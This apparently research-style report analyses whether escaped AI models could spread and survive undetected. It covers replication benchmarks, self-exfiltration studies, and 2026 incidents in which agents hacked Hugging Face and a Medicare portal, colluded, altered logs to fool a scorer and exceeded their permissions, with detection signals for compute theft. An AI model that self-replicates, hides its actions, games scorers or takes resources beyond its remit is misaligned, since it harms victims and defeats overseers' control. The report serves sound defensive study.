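Ngo and Wijk were largely answering different questions. Ngo asked whether escaped agents could grow into a serious threat before somebody suppressed them, while Wijk asked whether anyone could eliminate all of them. The formula above shows how they can both be right. As the number of machines rises, somebody is more likely to find at least one, but defenders are less likely to find them all unless each discovery leads to the next.

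For a given number of chips, the difficulty of shutting down an escaped model also depends on where the chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Barnett wrote with two colleagues, describes an optimistic scenario in which an escaped system has reached only a few data centres that the authorities can easily locate and switch off. Shutting down a system that has spread across personal computers would be much harder. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett adds that nobody has a reliable way to verify that all copies of a model's weights are gone, so defenders couldn't be sure they had finished even after stopping every running copy. He also notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being capable of much harm, in which case eradicating them completely may not be worthwhile.

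People might not try to hunt down escaped models. One participant in 2024 put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at about 60%, and knew of no law in any country that prohibited them from existing. A proper response would need the cooperation of dozens of countries, or somebody willing to carry out cyberattacks inside the ones that refused. If the escaped models mostly behaved like small companies and minded their own business, the public might not care much. Ngo's picture of agents "constantly fighting off" human countermeasures and the third premise of the growth argument both assume that somebody is applying countermeasures.

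### Which premises have changed since 2024?

Models have become much more capable, which makes this discussion less hypothetical. The UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench* in April 2025, with 86 tasks that covered obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, copying a model onto new machines and keeping it running. The five frontier models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. By 2026, Air and colleagues had gotten models to copy themselves from machine to machine in a laboratory.

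This shortens Segerie's timeline of six months to five years, but it barely weakens Ngo's argument, because Ngo had already granted that models would acquire these abilities. He considered them a fairly low bar, useful mainly as a benchmark that was easier to measure than the dangers he took more seriously, such as misaligned models that companies deliberately deploy for sensitive work.

One of Ngo's premises, that stopping the payments would stop the model, has weakened. In the laboratory experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, open-weight models ran on machines the worm had hijacked, so nobody had to buy compute for them. These models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so the premise may still hold for a frontier model that needs a cluster.

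The 2026 post argued that it does hold, because compute that can run frontier models is too valuable for its owners to neglect. If somebody took over a data centre, the owners would switch it off and reset it. A stealthier takeover could use only a small share of the machines, which would leave the defenders with far more. The post forecast that escaped agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's inference compute at any one time. But even 1% would be a lot of compute. If two-thirds of the 15 million or more data-centre GPUs already shipped run inference, 1% is at least 100,000 chips, enough to run more than 7,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

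The minimum size of an operation looks smaller than it did in 2024. Greenblatt guessed then that a dangerous model's weights might take up 5 TB even after compression, and Wijk worked through a case with 10 TB of weights spread over 160 chips. Barnett puts the top open models at about 1 TB, which fits on thirteen chips, though the best closed models may be much larger. A seller might remember an order for 160 data-centre chips but probably wouldn't remember one for thirteen.

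Another trend supports Ngo's view. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a model work for longer on each problem, which takes more inference compute. Bollinger and colleagues conclude from this that weight theft is becoming a less central concern than what agents do with access to an AI company's servers. The trend also suggests that a model's ability depends more and more on how much hardware it has. The same weights that solve a hard problem in a developer's data centre might fail at it on thirteen chips, or take weeks. An escaped model that stayed small would then give up more ability than the 2024 participants assumed, and would have a stronger reason to grow. But the leading companies already use a double-digit percentage of all AI compute, by the 2026 post's estimate, and might use more than half within a few years, so an escaped model probably could not keep up with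 them.

### What evidence could settle the dispute?

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that somebody could check, at least roughly, in the records of human crime and espionage.

If size predicts discovery, large botnets and large thefts of computing should be discovered sooner than small ones. If the large ones last just as long, either each outsider is very unlikely to notice or the people who notice don't act. It would also help to know how often finding one machine has led investigators to the rest, because the third premise depends on it.

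The argument from obsolescence depends on how long quiet operations last. An escaped model might lose its edge over freely available models in three to ten months. If defenders usually find quiet intruders within a few weeks, persistence is a minor worry because the model will probably be gone before it is out of date. If some intruders last for years, a small model could go out of date and still be running when a pause, a war or a cheaper generation of chips changed its prospects.

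Ngo is confident that payments are easy to stop, but this assumes that cloud providers can tell an escaped model from an ordinary customer, or can at least demand proof that an escaped model couldn't supply. If they can do neither, an escaped model that grew by renting more servers would look to each provider like a successful start-up.

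## What have AI agents done when they could take resources or conceal their actions?

AI agents now have a record of their own, separate from that of human criminals and spies. Researchers have tested whether agents can copy themselves to new machines, and in 2026 several agents took things from real organisations without permission. This evidence bears on two separate questions. *Capability* is whether a model succeeds if it tries. *Propensity* is how often it tries. For any given situation:

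chance that it happens = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

A model can spread only if it is able to copy itself and tries to do so. One that kept trying without success would still leave many failed attempts for somebody to find.

### Can models copy themselves?

In April 2025, the best model tested on *RepliBench* scored above 50% on 15 of its 20 families of component tasks, or on 9 if only the hardest versions count. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance of success per attempt to score 50%. Scoring this way is reasonable for estimating what a model might eventually manage with repeated attempts. But at that success rate, more than nine in ten attempts on a real system would fail, and some of those failures might attract attention.

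The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get weights past realistic defences. The benchmark's makers expected models to do much better on the identity check with newer image generators.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and sometimes noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue. A capability test can therefore underestimate a model that doesn't cooperate. Testing the parts separately can also overestimate a model, because one that passes every part might still fail to put them together, although a model that fails a necessary part probably can't replicate.

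Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the whole process in May 2026 by telling each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model running there. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The last column below includes them as failures.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
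| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in nine months. The samples are small, but the plausible ranges for the true rates, about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, are far apart. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures for OpenAI's models are probably already too low.

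Breaking in was usually easier than leaving a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but left a working copy in only 19%. A slightly different model with 35 billion parameters gained control in 81% of runs and left a working copy in 13%. The models mostly failed at moving a very large file and getting the software to run. At this level of ability, defenders might therefore find more machines that have been broken into but not put to use than machines running a model.

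The copies could also make further copies. In one trial, a 27-billion-parameter model started on a machine in Canada and spread to three more, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

#### How far the laboratory result carries

The targets were easy to break into because each server had one simple, well-known type of weakness, no other defences, and nobody watching it. The researchers had also made sure that every target in the chain had a suitable data-centre chip, and the agent could always reach the next target at the same address. A model in the real world would first have to find such machines, and most computers that are easy to break into don't have an 80 GB chip.

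The researchers gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy instead of their own, because outsiders can use Claude and GPT only through the developers' servers. The experiment showed that Opus 4.6 can break into a vulnerable server and install another developer's model. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first need to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the experiment didn't test. Some agents skipped the copying and downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, which wouldn't be possible for a closed model because its weights aren't public.

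The test also did not measure how long copies survived. A run counted as a success once the copy answered requests, though the machine's owner could discover and remove it the next day. We can therefore learn much from the experiment about how an escaped model might spread in its first few hours, but very little about what would happen over the following months.

Even with these limits, the trend is in some tension with developers' policies. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has removed replication from the list of capabilities that can delay a release.

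### Do models try when nobody tells them to?

All of those agents were told to replicate, so whether they refused or obeyed is weak evidence of what they would do without such instructions. A model that refuses an order to break into a server might still do it for some other reason, and a model that obeys might never have thought of it alone.

Other laboratory studies come closer by giving the model a reason to copy itself and letting it decide whether to do so. Air and colleagues cite two such studies. In Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under operational pressure. In Meinke and colleagues (2024), frontier models that learned they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server.

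Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Their team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated thirteen models, from 27 billion parameters to at least a trillion, and added a self-replication scenario in which the agent faces a persistent threat of termination. They looked for agents that take more and more resources, and for behaviour aimed at survival.

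Scenarios like this can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. The researcher has supplied a threat, a means of escape and often little else to do, which is rare in ordinary use. Models are also trained on a great deal of fiction about computers that resist being switched off, and may be imitating it. But some *RepliBench* models behaved better once they identified the simulation, so an artificial test can understate bad behaviour as well as overstate it.

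#### Evidence from ordinary users

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that searches conversations users have posted publicly, rather than artificial scenarios, for signs of scheming, deception and similar behaviour. It has counted 698 incidents in about 183,000 shared transcripts, or roughly one in 260. Bollinger and colleagues rate this kind of evidence as highly feasible to collect and highly valuable. Only one other trace on their list of twelve, an agent doing far more than its task requires, gets the top mark on both.

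The figure of one in 260 could be higher or lower than the rate at which AI systems actually misbehave. People post conversations that surprised them, which inflates the figure, but they can't post misbehaviour they never noticed, which includes any successful deception. Bollinger and colleagues describe the incidents as precursor behaviours, not as confirmed cases of lost control.

The method would also work less well on an escaped model because, unlike a chatbot, it has no user who can see what it writes and complain. The Observatory would instead depend on a stranger who dealt with the model, found it odd and posted the exchange.

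AI companies can see much more of what their own agents do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which assessed the internal agents of four leading developers, concluded that agents could probably start a small unauthorised operation but not sustain it against investigation. This conclusion applied to agents inside companies that were, in principle, monitoring them. A few months later, OpenAI demonstrated in detail how well such monitoring worked.

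### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test the models' full capabilities, and was supposed to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and found each other while doing so.

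METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did next. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. (Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, had argued about escaped models in the 2024 debate.)

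#### What the agents took, and why

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a sandbox that somebody else was renting from the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service.

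The agents took computing resources in a sense, but the published accounts describe them using these machines to reach and move data, not to run models. The models still ran on chips OpenAI was paying for.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, whereas early press coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

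The agents collected internet access, passwords, servers and allies because these seemed useful for passing a test. This motive is very different from the drive to survive that the termination tests look for, and it may be more worrying because it is so ordinary. A hard enough task and a lot of persistence might lead an escaped model to start acquiring compute, even if it had no special desire for it.

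METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But these agents were an unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company also found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended methods. A model with different training might well have given up on the impossible tasks.

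#### What they tried to hide

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. The falsifications METR found were small tests. During the period METR examined, the agents didn't find a way to rewrite existing entries.

In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than the people running the test. They had no need to, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked how an agent got its answer. This makes the concealment look less like a plot against OpenAI. But a false record still misleads investigators who read it, and METR says it cannot rule out more skilful falsification that it missed.

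The investigation had other limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals didn't affect its conclusions. OpenAI also supplied the roughly $400,000 of computing credits used in the analysis. These limits applied even though the developer held about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning during the incident. Anyone investigating an escaped model would have no transcripts unless they found the machine it was running on.

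#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its anomaly-detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security records, connected several signals that together pointed to an intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it could not identify whose system it was.

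The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Two days is quick, but the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. Many of the agents' runs had also stopped by themselves at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so the incident doesn't show how Hugging Face would have fared against 700 agents that kept going.

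The company then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. It ran an open-weight model on its own hardware instead and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

OpenAI took much longer, even though the agents were on its own servers. It had several chances, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

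| Date in 2026 | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an early message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to agents in a test and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service crashed under the agents' traffic | Staff found that agents had taken it over, shut it down, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
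| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff stopped the tests and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible nine days after the first command on a Hugging Face server and 55 days after the first sighting of forbidden internet access. Before that, on 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

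The growth argument assumes that outsiders may notice a large operation and that those who notice will act. Detection went fairly well in this case, with OpenAI's staff or tools picking up something on three separate occasions before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the response failed. On 27 June the people on call knew that agents were communicating through an improvised message board and using a shared service to move around the network, and they let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board even after the crash in July. These failures aren't very surprising, because the agents were supposed to be hacking something, and suspicious activity is easy to mistake for a normal part of a hacking test.

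The crash on 4 July is the affair's clearest example of size leading to exposure. So many agents were using the service that it crashed, so nobody had to interpret a subtle pattern. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similarly conspicuous failure from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business responded to a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Defenders can hardly miss an outage, but an operation has to be quite large or clumsy to cause one.

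The alert on 19 July involved some luck. It came from activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody connected the two until the companies compared their evidence, which both were willing to share within hours. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

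Cleaning up after the agents took longer than discovering what they had done. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down, but six days later they shut down another version that was still running. A developer can overlook a running copy even in its own data centres, where it has every record, so outsiders searching other people's machines should expect to miss some too.

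### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks.

The agent was working on a question about medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, taken credentials or kept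 access.

Again, the agent was trying to complete an ordinary task. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, and unlike the agents at Hugging Face, it wasn't taking a hacking test. The case is therefore better evidence of agents' propensity to hack, even though the damage was much smaller. This agent, too, was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its records of billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, and did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. In *How we will do better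 for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

Nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email arrived. At Hugging Face, 700 agents over three days set off an alarm, while one agent on one morning at the statistics portal did not. The difference in size may explain this, but two cases can't establish it, because the targets also differed. Hugging Face is a technology company with an AI system reading its security records, so it might have caught a single agent too, and the statistics portal might have missed a hundred agents.

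Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. People also use AI agents to commit crimes, but those campaigns are weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, because a person chose the target.

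Most of the publicly known incidents are ones that developers could find in their own logs. OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach two months later because it had recorded the agent's actions and could search the records once it had a reason to. A model running on other people's hardware would leave no record in those logs. If such a model had carried out the breach, only Services Australia would have been in a position to catch it, and the agency learned of the actual breach from an email.

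## How is stolen computing noticed?

If an escaped model ran on hijacked machines, its survival would depend on how soon the owners noticed. Criminals have been stealing computing power for years, and much of the public record of how victims find out concerns *cryptojacking*, the use of someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Some cryptocurrencies reward computers for winning a guessing contest. A computer that makes more guesses earns more coins on average, so a miner can always use more processing power. The hardware and electricity often cost more than the coins are worth, but someone who mines on stolen computing doesn't pay for them.

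Cryptojacking, the use of stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, is the best-documented kind of computing theft. This is partly because mining earns money only while it is running, so thieves keep it going as long as they can and the evidence builds up. Cloud providers and security companies also see many victims at once, and they publish what they find, partly to sell their products.

### What gives a miner away?

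The most obvious sign is an unexpected bill. Cloud customers usually pay for what their accounts use, so mining appears as extra charges. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) puts the potential cost of hijacked cloud computing at $10,000 to more than $100,000. But a bill may arrive weeks after the theft began, and it shows only that somebody used a lot of computing, not what for. If a company owns its servers, the theft only slightly increases its electricity bill.

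Mining also keeps processors busy day and night. An ordinary office computer is busy mainly when somebody is using it, so a steady heavy load at three in the morning looks odd. Monitoring software can check for this, and people sometimes notice it themselves because the machine becomes slow, hot or noisy.

A thief who controls a cloud account can also start new machines at the owner's expense. According to SC Media, Microsoft found that one group attacking the education sector had used a guest account to set up more than 200 containers for mining cryptocurrency. (A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others on the same machine.) The account's owner could recognize 200 extra containers as a problem without knowing anything about cryptocurrency.

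The most specific sign is contact with a mining *pool*, a service that combines the guesses of many computers and shares out the rewards. Most miners join one because a single computer working alone might wait years for a reward. Each computer has to stay in contact with the pool. Defenders keep lists of known pools, and there is no good reason for a hospital's computers to contact one.

Defenders can look for the mining program too. Security software recognises known threats by matching programs against written descriptions called *signatures*, and thieves often use the same free mining program, XMRig. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes several thefts in which attackers installed XMRig about 48 hours after a serious software flaw was made public. An escaped model that broke into a machine through a well-known flaw might find a miner already running there.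 The miner would compete with the model for the processor and give the owner a reason to investigate.

A higher bill, a heavier load and new machines would appear whatever the thief was computing. A defender can identify the activity much more easily from contact with a mining pool or the presence of XMRig, a mining program, but these signs help only if the thief is mining cryptocurrency.

### How did USAID find out?

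In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft told the US Agency for International Development (USAID) that someone had broken into one of its administrator accounts. The attacker had got in by guessing passwords and then created a second account, according to agency documents described in FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*. The attacker used both accounts to mine cryptocurrency on machines that USAID rented from Microsoft's cloud service, leaving the agency with about $500,000 in charges.

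USAID learned of the theft from its supplier, Microsoft. The agency began continuously monitoring its cloud system's security alerts only afterwards, so any alerts raised during the mining may have gone unread. After Microsoft got in touch, the system's manager deleted the accounts used in the attack, wiped the attacker's files, tightened the password rules and required everyone to give a second proof of identity when logging in.

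That last measure might well have prevented the theft. Microsoft has investigated cases in which attackers hijacked cloud accounts for computing, and it says that almost none of the accounts required a second proof of identity. It saw no sign that the attackers had guessed passwords, and it suspects that the passwords had leaked. USAID's account had the same weakness, but its attacker guessed the password, which is less usual.

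FedScoop does not give a date for the break-in, so we know the size of the bill but not how long the mining lasted. At $100,000 a day, a thief would run up a $500,000 bill in five days. At $1 an hour per GPU, the round figure from the 2024 debate about escaped models, the same money would rent thirteen GPUs for more than four years. The five-day theft would be fairly easy to notice, and the four-year one much harder.

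It would also help to know what made Microsoft suspicious, but the company declined to comment. An escaped model on the same machines might have gone on running if Microsoft recognised the mining itself, but it would probably have been just as visible as the mining if Microsoft noticed an odd login or a jump in usage.

Victims often struggle to reconstruct what happened. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told FedScoop that cryptojackers frequently delete the traces of their break-in and switch off security products. A thief inside the victim's account has much less control over the cloud provider's billing records, which is one reason an outsider may notice the theft before the owner does.

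### What did a monitored company notice?

On 8 January 2026, CrowdStrike analysts monitoring a US technology company's systems detected an intruder using the company's cloud account for mining. The intruder had sent several thousand requests for new machines in several regions of the world, fast enough to suggest an automated tool. An ordinary administrator could have made any one of these requests. According to CrowdStrike, its analysts recognised the intrusion by connecting the sudden rush of new machines with other activity in the account, including a search for passwords and keys.

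None of those clues involved cryptocurrency. An escaped model that added machines to a victim's account at the same rate would have looked much the same, whatever it ran on them. The case therefore supports the argument that growth exposes an operation, at least when it is fast and somebody is paid to look for it, but it is much weaker evidence about slow growth. CrowdStrike concludes that organisations without continuous expert monitoring will struggle to detect hijacked resources. That may be true, but CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells such monitoring.

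The growth argument also assumes that discovering one part of an operation leads investigators to the others. In this case, the mining program came in a public package with more than a million downloads, and the coins went to a wallet, or cryptocurrency account, that had collected 88.89 Monero, worth about $41,000. Investigators who find the same package and the same wallet in two places can reasonably suspect the same thief, and some of the $41,000 may have come from other victims. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, because an automated operation may download the package again for every container it starts.

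Copies of an escaped model would probably have the same weights, even if they used different wallets. If the developer were willing to describe the weights file to other companies, those companies could search for it.

### What do the published figures count?

CrowdStrike reports that what it calls cloud-conscious eCrime rose 171% over the twelve months to June 2026, to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The category covers financially motivated criminals who target cloud systems to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency, abuse AI models or take digital assets, so the increase in mining alone could be much larger or smaller. The figure covers only CrowdStrike's customers and excludes government hackers. The percentage also doesn't show how many incidents there were.

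Part of the increase may also come from changes in what CrowdStrike looks for. Earlier editions of the report concentrated on attacks that a person carries out by hand, while this year's also covers automated ones. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* points out that the 171% is not comparable with the 136% increase CrowdStrike published in 2025. The older figure covered cloud intrusions generally and compared the first half of 2025 with all of 2024.

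Google Cloud publishes two sets of figures for the second half of 2025 that look almost contradictory:

| How intruders got in | Attacks on Google Cloud customers | Mandiant's cases on all major cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | 44.5% | 2% |
| Passwords and identities | 27.2% (weak or missing credentials) | 83% (all identity problems, including phishing) |
| Mistakes in settings | 21.0% | 7% |

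Both columns can be right, because they count different events. The customer figures come from a subset of the activity Google Cloud observed on its own service, and probably include many automated break-ins by miners who attack any machine with a known flaw. Companies tend to call in Mandiant, Google's investigation business, for more serious incidents.

Theft of computing also looks rare in Mandiant's cases, but they may undercount it. Intruders went after data in 73% of the cases, committed fraud or financial theft in 15%, and used the victim's systems to attack others in 5%. Another 3% involved ransomware, and the remaining 4% fell under "other". Mining has no category of its own, so it probably accounts for 4% of cases at most. But a company that finds a miner has run up a $20,000 bill may just delete the miner, change the passwords and pay, in which case no investigator would record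 the theft.

Even a security company with a lot of data reports only a tiny fraction of what it sees. CrowdStrike examines 7 trillion events a day and flags about 14 million of them as leads. It sends customers roughly 36,000 warnings a year, or about one for every 142,000 leads. Many leads presumably concern the same event or turn out to be harmless, and some may be real thefts that nobody recognised. Sophos (2026), another security company, describes the task as finding a single threat among billions of events. False alarms are hard to avoid when threats are that rare.

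These figures are evidence that stealing computing power is common and that defenders catch some of the thieves, but they don't give the share of thefts that victims discover or how long discovery usually takes. Those two numbers would be the most useful for judging an escaped model's chances.

### What happens when thieves steal AI access?

LLMjacking takes several forms. Sometimes the thief gains access to a company's account with an AI provider and sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. In other cases, the thief finds an AI server that the victim runs. In the mildest form, which hardly involves a break-in, people persuade a shop's customer-service chatbot to write code for them.

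An escaped model could use a stolen account to query another company's model, but it couldn't run its own weights, because the provider still controls the chips. A hijacked server might let it load its own weights if it gained full control of the machine and the machine had enough memory. Many thieves don't need that much control because they use whatever model is already there.

Stolen accounts can run up large bills. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Cloud, 2026) reported losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars and an underground market for stolen AI credentials. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thief's access (*Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million*, The Hacker News, 2026). The findings come from responding to incidents at several cloud and AI providers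 (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026), so they cover cases in which the victim or its provider noticed something and asked for help.

At $100,000 a day, a bill takes ten days to reach $1 million. The two figures may come from different victims, but they suggest that even a very expensive theft can go on for days. A large bill helps stop a theft only once somebody reads it and finds out which password or key the thief is using.

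Google contrasts these sudden spikes with the gradual drain of cryptojacking. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model on thirteen GPUs would cost $312 a day at $1 an hour per GPU, and $100,000 is about 320 times that. Judging by the bill alone, a single copy would look more like cryptojacking than like the worst LLMjacking. Defenders who base their alerts on reports of million-dollar thefts might miss it.

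AI providers can also detect stolen use from the requests they receive. In one case CrowdStrike describes, an attacker with a stolen cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests to an AI service in two minutes. The victim may also notice when its own AI tools stop working, since stolen use can exhaust the company's quota. An escaped model that ran its own weights instead of using a provider's AI service would produce neither sign.

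#### What have decoy servers recorded?

Many LLMjackers resell the access they steal, so they have reason to use it quickly, before the owner cancels it. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe one such business, which their colleagues at Pillar Security discovered with a *honeypot*, a decoy that looks like a badly protected AI server. The decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. According to Techzine, the operation scanned the internet for unprotected AI servers, tested the ones it found, and sold access to models from more than 30 providers at a discount of 40% to 60%. Attackers typically tried to exploit a server within hours after it appeared in public internet scans.

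Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a similar experiment, in which an investigator disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, as a powerful private AI server. Strangers found it within three hours. Symantec, another security company, ran its own decoy in 2026 and recorded requests from tens of thousands of addresses.

| Decoy | Period | Total recorded | What the visitors wanted |
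|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar Security | 40 days | 35,000 attack sessions | Access to AI models; by the end, 60% of the traffic was one separate group's reconnaissance |
| Raspberry Pi | A month | Over 113,000 requests | AI in 23% of requests |
| Symantec | From setup to October 2026 | Over 127,000 requests | Mostly reconnaissance, trying out stolen keys and looking for configuration files |

Unlike the other data, decoy records include visits that a real victim would never notice. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so its operator can count every visit. But these counts don't measure theft, because automated scanners contact almost everything on the internet. More than three-quarters of the requests to the Raspberry Pi had nothing to do with AI. The totals also can't be compared with each other, because one session may contain many requests. They give a rough idea of how many people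 are looking for AI servers to steal, but not of how many succeed.

Thieves find the AI servers that are easiest to take over within hours, and some of those servers are decoys that belong to security researchers. An escaped model that looked for unprotected servers might have to compete with the thieves, and the researchers might detect it.

Some thieves have found other uses for stolen AI computing. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that attackers are using it to build AI agents for hacking. Others take over AI systems and then mine cryptocurrency. In July 2026, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described miners on hijacked AI gateways, which are servers that pass a company's requests on to AI models. A month later, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath of Microsoft, 2026) reported mining among the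 attacks on similar systems. In such cases, the ordinary signs of mining may reveal an intruder who could also have misused the AI.

### What did Symantec's decoy catch?

In October 2026, Symantec described an AI agent that its human operators had designed to combine LLMjacking with cryptojacking. According to Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the agent was meant to find unprotected AI models on the internet and use one to plan its attacks. Its own tools would then scan for further victims, break into them, steal data and install miners. Its instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent was to keep infecting new machines and installing miners by itself.

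Symantec obtained these instructions because the operators sent them to the decoy in the summer, expecting a real model to carry them out. A day later, a second request arrived from a different address, containing a disguised script that would install XMRig. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the decoy recorded both requests and ran neither. The recordings are good evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but they don't show whether the agent mined any coins or how many real servers it took over.

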